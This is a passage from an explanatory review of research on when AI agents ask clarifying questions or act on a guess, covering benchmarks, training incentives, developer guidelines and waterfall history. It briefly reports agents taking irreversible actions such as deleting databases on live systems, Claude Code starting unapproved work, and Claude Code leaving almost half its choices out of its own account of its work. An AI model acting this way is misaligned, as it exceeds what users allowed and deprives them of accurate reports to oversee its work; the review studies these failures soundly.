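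On a set of 427 short programming problems, the system flagged 140 as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with programming experience answered the questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The participants could see the tests that later graded the programs, so they could give more exact answers than most people who want a program written. The gain was almost as large on a version of the problem set with about a hundred tests per problem, which suggests that their answers did more than pass on the expected outputs.

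Sampled programs can also differ because one of them has a bug, and the system then asks about a request that was clear. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tried to avoid this by starting from the question:

1. The model writes candidate questions over several rounds, until it runs out of new ones, and drafts two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. For the latter, it has to quote the passage that contains the answer.
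3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs agree on it. The question survives if the two groups produce different outputs for at least one input.
4. After each reply, the model chooses another surviving question or stops.

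An agent that applied the third step to the sales report would build it twice, once with fiscal quarters and once with calendar quarters. At the company whose fiscal year starts in January, the two reports would match, so the agent would drop the question.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. They compared it with ClarifyGPT, with a model that simply decided for itself, and with Ask-or-Assume, in which a second agent reviews each decision to ask or to write code. Precision is the share of questions asked that targeted a missing detail not yet covered. Recall is the share of missing details that the questions covered, and F1 combines the two into one score. The averages for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were:

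| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

Only about one in six of ClarifyGPT's questions was useful, while models that decided for themselves missed four-fifths of the gaps. CONTRA did better on both counts, but the finished programs were barely better. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the tasks with CONTRA, 64.0% with ClarifyGPT and 62.5% when it decided for itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1.2 percentage points more tasks with CONTRA than when it decided for itself.

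One possible reason, based on the ask-or-act rule, is that CONTRA checks that two answers would lead to different programs but doesn't estimate how likely each answer is or how much the difference matters. If the model's default was right, a question about it counts as a success but adds nothing to the program. The method also needs six programs for each question it tests. A version that tests questions only when the model is about to ask them cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%, with little change in F1 for three of the four models.

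Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) moved this work into training in *Asking What Matters*. To measure which kinds of missing information hurt most, they first removed different kinds of detail from reports of real software faults and had a coding agent try to fix the faults. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing information about the error itself, such as the error message, had the strongest association with failure, ahead of missing details about how to implement the fix. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

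CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, writes questions before the agent starts work. Its training reward has four equal parts, which favour questions that the report hasn't already answered, that aren't generic or repetitive, that a user could answer, and that ask for the kinds of information that mattered most in the first experiment. A user can respond to "Share the stack trace" by copying and pasting the program's record of where it failed, but "What is the middleware execution order?" asks about the inside of the software, which most users know nothing about.

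On 250 faults, with a simulated user, the results were:

| Who wrote the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (agent had the full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three faults out of 250, so they are effectively tied, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Even with the full reward, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the full report. For one fault in a plotting library, GPT-5 nano asked only about things the report already covered, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked nothing.

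This approach takes little compute because the model no longer has to estimate the value of each question. But it learns only which details usually matter. For example, an error message may be the most useful detail in most fault reports but irrelevant to one about a missing feature.

### Scoring missed and needless questions

A test that counts only missed questions or only needless ones rewards a useless habit, because an agent can miss very little by asking about everything and can avoid needless questions by never asking. Two recent tests for programming agents show how hard it is to count both errors.

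*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the 419 tasks that CONTRA later used. Two doctoral students took complete programming problems, deleted one to three details from each, and wrote a key question and answer for every deletion. The model may ask one question per turn. If it asks a key question, it gets the answer. Otherwise, it is told that the point is not ambiguous.

The first score rewards asking key questions early. If $h_i$ is 1 when turn $i$ covers a new key question and 0 otherwise, then for a model that asks $n$ questions about a task with $K$ key questions,

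$$\mathrm{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

In a task with two key questions, a model that asks a useless question, then a key one, and then stops scores $0.63/1.63$, or 0.39. A model that asks one key question and stops scores a perfect 1, even though it never asked the other, because the denominator counts only the turns it used. A model that asks both key questions and then three pointless ones also scores 1.

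A second score, Optimal Round Adherence, covers these cases by comparing the number of rounds with the ideal number. The ideal, $m$, is one round for each key question and one for writing the program. With the settings that Fang and colleagues chose, the score for $n$ rounds simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ORA} = 2^{-4(n-m)^2/m^2}.$$

With the programming round included, the model that stopped one question too early scores 0.73, and the one that asked three pointless questions scores 0.06. This score has the opposite weakness, since a model can ask two pointless questions and still get a perfect 1, so neither score is very informative without the other.

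Of the six models in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 0.30 on the first score and 0.50 on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.29 questions per task. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.22, more than the tasks needed, but often asked about the wrong things. When a task had two missing details, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones aren't reliably better. In the CONTRA experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.34 on the first score when it decided for itself, while Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 reached only 0.17 and 0.16.

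The model may have lost some points unfairly. One task asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators deleted an example in which "ABC" becomes "ABCBA", and the model wrongly produced strings like "ABCCBA". But the request still contained the word "shortest", so a careful programmer would have had no reason to ask. And if experts rarely agree on the best question, a model may lose points for asking a good question that the annotators didn't think of.

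*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) turns 750 programming problems into 2,250 ambiguous tasks by altering them in three ways: removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. It measures what share of the missing conditions an agent recovers and, on average, in which turn. A combined score gives full credit for a condition recovered in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third and nothing if the agent never recovers it.

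The combined score is higher when a model recovers the same share of the conditions in fewer turns. Two coding models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder, recovered almost the same share (64.3% and 64.0%), but Qwen3-Coder had a combined score of 0.456, compared with 0.365 for Qwen2.5-Coder, because it took an average of 1.6 turns instead of 2.4. GPT5-Coder had the highest combined score, 0.722, partly because it put several questions in one message.

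This score counts turns rather than questions, so an agent could get full marks by sending fifty questions in its first message, as long as they covered everything. ClarEval also contains no clear tasks, so an agent never loses points for asking when it should have started work. The CONTRA experiment measures this with 80 complete tasks. With the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, the coding agent OpenHands asked at least one question on 32.5% of the complete tasks, while Claude Code and CONTRA did so on 5%.

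A score that counts both missed and needless questions also depends on how heavily each error is weighted. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may suit an assistant drafting a sales report. When the assistant is about to email forty people, failing to ask a necessary question is much worse than asking a needless one.

### When to stop asking

After each answer, the agent chooses again whether to act or ask another question. In principle, it can apply the same rule each time and stop asking when no single answer would help enough to justify the question. But this can make it stop too soon, because some answers are useful only together.

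Suppose the agent has no idea whether the manager means fiscal or calendar quarters, or whether to deduct refunds. The report is useless unless both choices are right, a useless report wastes an hour, and each reply takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the agent guesses both, it has a three-in-four chance of failing, so the expected loss is 45 minutes. If it asks one question and guesses the other answer, the expected loss is $20 + 30 = 50$ minutes, which is worse. Asking both questions separately takes 40 minutes, which is better than either, and asking them in one message takes 20.

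To catch such cases, the agent has to look further ahead. Let $b$ stand for its current beliefs about what the person wants, and $b_a$ for its beliefs after hearing the answer $a$. The value of being in that position is

$$V(b) = \max\left\{\max_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[U(x,\theta)\right],\;\; \max_{q}\left[-c + \sum_{a} P(a \mid q, b)\,V(b_a)\right]\right\}.$$

The first option is to act now. The second is to ask the best question, accept the penalty for asking it, and then face the same choice with better information. The agent should stop asking and act when the first option is at least as good as the second. Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, calculating it requires working through every possible conversation to its end, which is practical only when there are few questions and few possible answers.

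Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, kept their test small enough to make such a comparison. A model gets an ambiguous question, such as one about a contestant who could be either of two people, and has up to five turns to clarify it with a simulated user. It earns 1 point for ending with the right reading and loses points for every token it writes and for unhelpful questions, such as those about something already settled. A planner that knows the possible readings and the questions that distinguish them provides a reference score.

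A model's regret is the planner's score minus its own. Normalised regret divides this by the planner's advantage over the best strategy that answers immediately. A value of 0 means that the model matched the planner, and a value of 1 means that it did no better than that strategy. Four of the models compare as follows:

| Model | Right reading | Turns spent asking | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
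| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right reading as often as GPT-4.1, but its extra questions cancelled almost all the benefit of asking. Ta and colleagues attribute K2Think V2's very low score partly to excessive turns. But it used more than ten times as many tokens per turn as Llama 4 Scout, so most of the loss must come from the length of its output. Tokens are a poor measure of a person's time, since a model can use thousands on reasoning that the user never reads.

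When the simulated user gave contradictory answers, Qwen 3.5 Flash spent 2.3 turns asking questions instead of 1.1, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.40. The test also deducts the same one point for every wrong reading, though Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) examines when models stop talking to the user and commit to a task. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a decision maker who can't see the true state directly. Here the hidden state includes the task the user has in mind and how much of it they have expressed. A simulated user might start with "I need something to keep him busy" when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The model can talk to the user for up to 15 turns before committing.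 After each turn, the researchers separately ask it to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct.

On average, the 14 models ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. Random guessing would succeed in about 7%. Each model also stopped asking questions after a similar number of turns in all three areas. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns, while the small Qwen3.5-9B took between six and nine. An agent that weighed the value of another question would presumably stop at different times for different tasks, so the stopping point seems to depend more on the model than on that value.

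More turns don't help much if the questions are poor. In a smaller experiment with five products, people who took the model's place identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models read the people's conversations, their median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could work out the answer from a good conversation, but their own questions hadn't produced one.

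Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for ranking the right product highly and a small penalty for each turn. Its success rate on new shopping tasks rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, and the average conversation became one turn shorter.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

In practice, the value of $p$ in the ask-or-act rule comes from the model. For the email to the sales department, the agent should ask if it is less than 98.3% sure. If it is 99% confident, it calculates an expected loss of 1.2 minutes, less than the two minutes it takes to ask, so it sends the email. But if the agent is right only 80% of the time when it claims 99%, the true expected loss is 24 minutes. Higher stakes move the threshold closer to certainty, so small errors in confidence matter more.

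Dai and colleagues measured how often models are sure of the wrong task. They called a model confident when its ranking showed less uncertainty than in the median conversation. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B was confident and right in 11% of conversations and confident and wrong in 53%, so it was wrong in more than four-fifths of the cases where it was confident. Training reduced this to just over half. A larger model can make this mistake more often. On professional tasks, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B was right more often than the 9-billion-parameter version, but it was confident and wrong in 16.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% for the smaller model.

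As in the guessing games, the problem is worst when the correct reading isn't among those the agent considers, because the agent gives it no probability. If the company reports sales in quarters of exactly thirteen weeks, an agent choosing between fiscal and calendar quarters can assign 99% probability to one of them and still be wrong. Similarly, if all the programs that ClarifyGPT samples make the same mistaken assumption, their outputs match and the system treats the request as clear.

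Models can often think of the missing question when told to look for it. In the first step of CONTRA, about four rounds of writing candidate questions were enough to find most of the key questions in the benchmark. The later steps lost many of them, and the questions the system finally asked covered only 38%. A separate review can help too. Fang and colleagues also built a tool for Claude Code that reviews the agent's choices after it has changed a program. On 40 small tasks, the tool listed 262 choices, 116 of which the agent had left out of its own account of its work.

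A simpler precaution is to cap how much confidence the agent may claim before it does something irreversible. With a cap of 95%, the expected loss from the email is at least six minutes, so the agent will always ask before sending it. The cap doesn't affect the draft, because the agent needs to be only 60% sure to go ahead with that. But the confirmation can catch the thirteen-week quarters only if it shows the manager the actual dates. If the agent just asks "Shall I send it?", the manager may say yes without noticing the mistake.

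## Why language models act on one reading

Most language models respond to the manager's request for quarterly sales by writing a report. They can usually work out that "quarterly" has two readings if someone tells them to look for gaps, but they seldom ask about it on their own. They behave this way partly because of how they produce text and partly because of what their training rewarded.

### How one reading takes over

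A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Before the first token, those probabilities can reflect several readings of the request. If $r$ stands for a reading, the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r).$$

This is an idealisation, since a model needn't keep an explicit list of readings. Suppose it gives 70% to fiscal quarters and 30% to calendar quarters. The sum then has two terms, but the reply is a single text, and a report that begins "Q1 (February–April)" fits only one of them. If that heading would appear in 95% of the fiscal reports the model might write and in 1% of the calendar ones, then once it is on the page the probability of the fiscal reading is

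$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.01} \approx 99.6\%.$$

The model computes every later token from text that includes the heading, so the tables, the chart and the covering email will almost certainly use fiscal quarters too. An agent also saves files and reads them back later, which carries the choice into the next task. Fang and colleagues point out that in programming, further development builds on an unstated assumption, which then takes more and more work to correct.

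Running the model again might produce the calendar version, but choosing at random satisfies fewer managers overall. If 70% of the managers who send this request mean fiscal quarters, an agent that always picks fiscal quarters satisfies 70% of them. An agent that randomly picks fiscal quarters 70% of the time and calendar quarters 30% of the time satisfies only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. An agent that must answer at once with a single version therefore does best by choosing the most likely reading, although the other 30% of managers will get the wrong report every time.

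When a request doesn't specify the fiscal or calendar year, a language model could write a report for either one or ask which is meant. Being unsure doesn't by itself make the model likely to ask, because the probability may be split between the two kinds of report. Whether it asks depends on whether its training made questions a likely response to such requests.

### Missing a gap or ignoring it

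An agent that guesses silently may not have noticed the second reading, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. People miss readings too. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) used AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches. Up to five people had already answered each question. When annotators then looked specifically for other readings, they judged about 56% of the questions ambiguous and found 2.6 times as many answers to those.

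In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Qwen 3 Coder noticed an ambiguity. The model was working on a program that had to interpret two-digit years, and the description it received was too short to determine the correct rule. It recalled several conventions, including a fixed cutoff and a 50-year window that moves with the current date, then settled on an answer that turned out to be right. It had nobody to ask in that run, but it also didn't ask in the runs where it could.

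An agent that doesn't notice missing information needs a better way to search for possible questions, while one that notices it and acts anyway needs a reason to stop and ask. The second failure seems to account for a good part of the problem, since the models in Fang and colleagues' experiments could write most of the key questions when told to list candidates.

### What 500 software faults showed

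*Ambig-SWE* is the most detailed test of whether coding agents ask when they should. Vijayvargiya and colleagues started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. Human reviewers had already confirmed that these reports contained enough information. The researchers used them in three settings:

- In the full setting, the agent got the complete report and could not ask anything.
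- In the hidden setting, it got a short summary by GPT-4o, which had instructions to leave out the details needed for a solution. Again it could not ask.
- In the interactive setting, it got the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who had the complete report and knew which files needed changes. If the report didn't contain an answer, the simulated user said so.

A separate experiment tested whether agents detect missing information. The researchers gave each agent either the full report or the summary, allowed it to ask questions, and recorded whether it asked any within its first three turns. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking. The neutral version told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The moderate version told it to check carefully for missing information and skip questions only if it was absolutely sure.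 The strong version added that its success depended on having every relevant detail. Without any instruction about asking, the models almost never asked.

In this table, the first figure is the share of summaries about which the model failed to ask, and the second is the share of complete reports about which it asked needlessly:

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
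| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly whether to ask 89% of the time when strongly encouraged to ask, but only 74% of the time with the neutral wording, when it didn't ask about almost half of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked with any wording, so it scored 50%. Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, including 95% of the complete reports, but it made DeepSeek ask less. For most of these models, the instructions changed how often they asked much more than how well they could tell a complete report from a summary.

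The summaries should have been easy to recognise as underspecified. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real reports that reviewers had marked as underspecified, and found that the real ones contain more error messages and code, which could make their gaps harder to see. But some of the "missed" questions may not have been necessary, because Claude Sonnet 4 often made up for missing details by exploring the code and trying several fixes.

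To measure how much asking helps, the researchers required the models to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full performance, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. All six models did significantly better than with the summary alone and significantly worse than with the full report. Qwen 3 Coder kept skipping the questions, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only write questions.

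The better models also asked different questions. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and averaged four questions about things it could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six, many about details already in the code, and gained only slightly more information than Claude. An agent preparing the sales report could open last year's report before asking the manager about the format.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still don't ask about most missing details. In Fang and colleagues' October 2026 experiment, when models could decide whether to ask, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the needed questions, Grok 4.5 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. GPT-5.5 asked few questions, but 59% of them were useful. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and one missing detail is harder to spot than a missing page, so these figures don't show that detection has got worse since Claude Sonnet 4.

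Training can teach a language model when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained this way. On a test with both vague and complete instructions, it asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. The test's instructions are much simpler than a description of a software fault, but the result suggests that the reluctance to ask isn't inherent to language models.

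### What training rewards

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on human preferences. In the standard method, raters see a conversation and compare two possible next replies, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they preferred. Raters don't see what would follow either reply, so they can see the value of a finished report more easily than that of a question like "Fiscal or calendar year?", which is useful only because of the reply that would come after it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leads raters to prefer complete answers, even presumptuous ones.

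One remedy is to have raters wait one more exchange before judging the conversation. Suppose seven of ten raters want a report by fiscal quarter and three want one by calendar quarter. If the model assumes fiscal quarters, its report satisfies seven raters. If it asks first, each rater answers and then judges the resulting report, so a good question can satisfy all ten. When asking and answering directly score equally, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

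Zhang and colleagues tested this with three small models, using simulated raters. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how well the model's answers matched what different users wanted:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after learning from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with added single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
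| Asks, with added ratings of the whole exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rating the whole exchange taught the models to ask better clarifying questions than rating a single reply did. But asking first, instead of answering at once, improved scores on unambiguous questions about as much as on ambiguous ones, and more for two of the three models. Gemma's score on unambiguous questions rose from 26.1 to 40.7. The simulated user knew the right answer, and its replies could still hint at it even though the researchers removed any that contained it. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it agreed with human judgements of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising which questions it could answer correctly without asking.

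The experiment shows that the remedy helps, but not that single-reply ratings caused the problem. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause more directly in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They studied grounding, the linguistic term for what people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. They took 300 human conversations from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, given the conversation up to that point. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the lessons, teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the model.

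In the support conversations, an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as people did (in 29% of messages, compared with 28%), while the version behind ChatGPT did so in only 11%. Shaikh and colleagues also compared the open model Mistral before and after preference training, and concluded that this training erodes grounding. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages, but clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases. The comparison therefore supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion more strongly for follow-up questions than for clarifying ones, and the models it covers are now outdated.

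Coding agents have a further reason to guess, because the usual tests of their ability give them nobody to ask. In the standard form of SWE-bench, an agent gets a problem report and must produce a fix. If it has a 5% chance of guessing a missing detail, guessing earns 5% of a point on average and asking earns nothing. Under the ask-or-act rule, asking loses as much as a wrong guess, so the threshold $1 - c/L$ falls to zero and the agent should never ask, however unsure it is. An agent trained on many such tasks would learn to guess instead of asking.

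Qwen 3 Coder behaved like such an agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe it as following a fixed routine for SWE-bench problems. Even when the simulated user told it which files to change, it searched the code for them again, and it solved slightly fewer problems with this information than without it (52% against 55%). The researchers didn't have access to its training, so the link between this behavior and benchmarks is a plausible inference.

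### What developers ask for

The companies that train these models now publish instructions about ambiguity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to respond to an unclear request with "a robust answer or a safe guess" where they can, and to state assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate". They should assume that a user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When a model acts as an agent, the emphasis shifts to avoiding irreversible harm. For example, if a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the model should offer to archive them instead and show a list before it unsubscribes from anything.

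Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, likewise asks the model Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a person who wants the flow of an essay improved probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic adds that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

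Both companies thus want their models to act on the most likely reading by default and to ask only in exceptional cases. They leave the model to judge when to ask, because "as appropriate" and "genuine" are open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that agents should fill in missing details while keeping side effects under control. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the specification.

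A harness can override such guidance. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept starting work that Milco had never approved. When Milco looked for the reason, the agent produced a paragraph from its standing instructions, according to which the user isn't watching and can't answer during the task, so a question would only block the work. This is one user's account, and it relies on the agent quoting its instructions correctly. But an agent with such an instruction is obeying it when it doesn't ask, so testing the agent would reveal little about whether the model had noticed the gap in the user's request.

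Anthropic has also measured how often Claude Code stops to ask, in a study of 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions reprinted by MarketNews. Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users tend to let the agent run and step in only when something goes wrong, so it matters more that the agent stops to ask.

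In Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, the main reasons for those stops were to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%), gather information about a fault (21%), and clarify a vague request (13%). If that last share also holds for the most complex goals, Claude clarified a vague request in about 2% of turns there. The total for clarifying questions in the broad sense is higher, because offering a choice of approaches also settles what the user wants. The study doesn't count questions that Claude should have asked but didn't. But the most common reason for people to interrupt, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context, and in at least some of those cases Claude could presumably have got it sooner by asking.

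### The case for guessing

If an agent's most likely reading is right nine times in ten, asking every time needlessly interrupts nine managers for each one it spares a correction. Many requests have only one sensible reading. Annotators searched for other readings of the AmbigQA questions and found none for 44% of them. An agent with good general knowledge can also often fill a gap in a request as well as the user could, as Qwen 3 Coder did with the two-digit years.

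A draft can also clarify an instruction, as a question would. A manager who couldn't have explained in advance how to treat refunds may see straight away that the draft's totals are too high. Reviewing the draft can also lead the manager to correct an assumption the agent hadn't identified, such as the length of a quarter.

This works only for choices that are visible in the draft. A total after refunds looks like any other total, so a manager who doesn't check it against another source will accept it. Reading a draft also takes longer than answering a question, and the manager may settle for a layout they wouldn't have chosen, because it is already there.

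The argument fails when the "draft" is an action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines agents that run live software, where an instruction may leave out which operation to perform, on what, or how widely. It lists cases in which agents from companies including Replit, Google, Anthropic and Cursor had taken irreversible actions on systems in use. If an agent deletes a database, the owner learns how it understood the instruction too late to correct it.

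### Building several versions

An agent can branch, covering several readings instead of asking the user or guessing one. In the simplest form of branching, it lists the readings or answers each in turn. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for a word that means "happy" and probably wants several to choose from. The ambiguous AmbigQA questions that Zhang and colleagues used for testing had an average of 3.7 answers each, and a reply can give four short answers in four lines.

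Running a model several times is a poor way to find those answers. Zhang and colleagues let their small models give as many different answers as each question had readings. This raised scores on ambiguous questions by about one point at most. Llama 3's score rose from 19.2 to 20.2, compared with 31.7 when it asked a clarifying question first. Repeated runs can produce the same reading in different words, or a different mistake about the same reading, so the model has to identify the readings before it can cover them.

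The number of versions grows quickly. If the sales report has five gaps with two options each, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible reports. An agent that guesses each option with 80% accuracy, independently of the others, gets all five right only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time, even though each guess is quite good. It can do better by building the most probable versions first:

| Versions built | Chance that one is right |
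|---|---|
| Only the best guess | 33% |
| Also every version with one guess changed (6) | 74% |
| Also every version with two guesses changed (16) | 94% |
| All of them (32) | 100% |

Six versions more than double the chance of success, but the next ten add only 20 percentage points. The manager also has to find the right version. Reading all 32 reports at two minutes each takes over an hour, far longer than answering five questions. Faster and cheaper models reduce the time and money needed to build the versions, but not the time needed to compare them.

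The agent can often avoid this growth by including the alternatives in a single report. If the gaps affect separate parts, five gaps with two alternatives each produce ten pieces to read instead of 32 reports. For example, the choice between slides and a spreadsheet doesn't affect whether the email should include customer names. But when gaps affect the same figures, the alternatives multiply. If the quarters could be fiscal or calendar and the sales gross or net, the agent needs four sets of totals, and a choice of two currencies raises that to eight.

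The agent can also use the versions without showing them to the manager. In Fang and colleagues' method, the computer compares the versions and the user sees only a question. Comparing the 32 reports this way is probably better than sending them to the manager. But if the agent has chosen the wrong sales database, every version is still wrong.

### Stating the assumption

An agent that states its assumptions can act on one reading and still give the user a chance to object. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London, including flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant sets out its plan in a short list and asks for corrections, so the user can approve the plan in a word. The plan assumes non-stop flights, three nights in the hotel and a budget of $4,000, which the user never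 mentioned.

How well this works depends on whether people read the list. Suppose the guesses for the same five gaps are each right 80% of the time, and the manager spots three out of four wrong ones. Each gap is then resolved correctly with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.95$, and all five are correct $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time, compared with 33% without listing the guesses. If the manager spots only one wrong guess in four, the figure falls to $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$, which is not much better than leaving the guesses unlisted.

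People may also stop reading if an agent asks them to approve too much. OpenAI warns that users who repeatedly have to confirm trivial steps could get into the habit of approving everything. The list should therefore leave out the font and put the mailing list near the top.

An agent can also agree on its assumptions in advance for a whole class of decisions. The *Model Spec* calls this a scope of autonomy: the person and the agent settle which subgoals the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The manager might let the agent choose any layout, as long as it checks before sending anything outside the company. In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, an agent filing expenses learns that a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap but doesn't know what the cap is, so it asks the user only for permission to look it up in the company's expense policy.

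Stated assumptions still cover only the choices that the agent has identified. In Fang and colleagues' test, Claude Code omitted almost half of its choices from its account of its work. A manager who approved such an account would approve the omitted choices without seeing them.

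## Waterfall, agile and specifications written for AI

Software teams argued about how much to specify up front long before language models could write programs. In a waterfall project, the team finishes each stage, such as writing the requirements, before starting the next, and the customer sees a working program near the end. An agile team delivers a small working version every few weeks and uses the customer's reactions to decide what to build next. Like agile development, clarifying questions depend on talking to the customer, but an AI agent can ask them all before it has built anything for the customer to react to.

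### What Royce recommended

In *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), Royce drew the diagram that people now call the waterfall, although he never used the word. It shows seven steps in sequence: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Royce, who had worked mostly on software for spacecraft missions, objected to following the steps strictly in order. A team finds out whether the program runs fast enough and fits in the computer's memory only in testing, near the end. If the program fails on either count, the redesign may conflict with the requirements, and the project can overrun by as much as 100%.

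Supporters of agile methods often quote Royce's remark that this process "is risky and invites failure". They seldom add that he also thought the approach "fundamentally sound", as Leanpub's history of the paper, *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, points out. Royce wanted to keep the sequence and add to it. He recommended that teams make a preliminary design early, plan the testing, involve the customer formally and write far more documentation. He suggested about 1,500 pages for $5 million of software, compared with 30 for hardware at the same price. He also wanted teams to "do it twice", for example by spending the first ten months of a thirty-month project on a pilot version.

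The pilot was meant to answer technical questions about speed and storage, not questions about what the customer wanted. Royce allowed a failed preliminary design to reopen the requirements, but only before final design and coding began, so the Leanpub chapter's claim that he never allowed this is slightly too strong. He wrote that what a design will do is "subject to wide interpretation even after previous agreement", so he wanted the customer to review the work at three later points.

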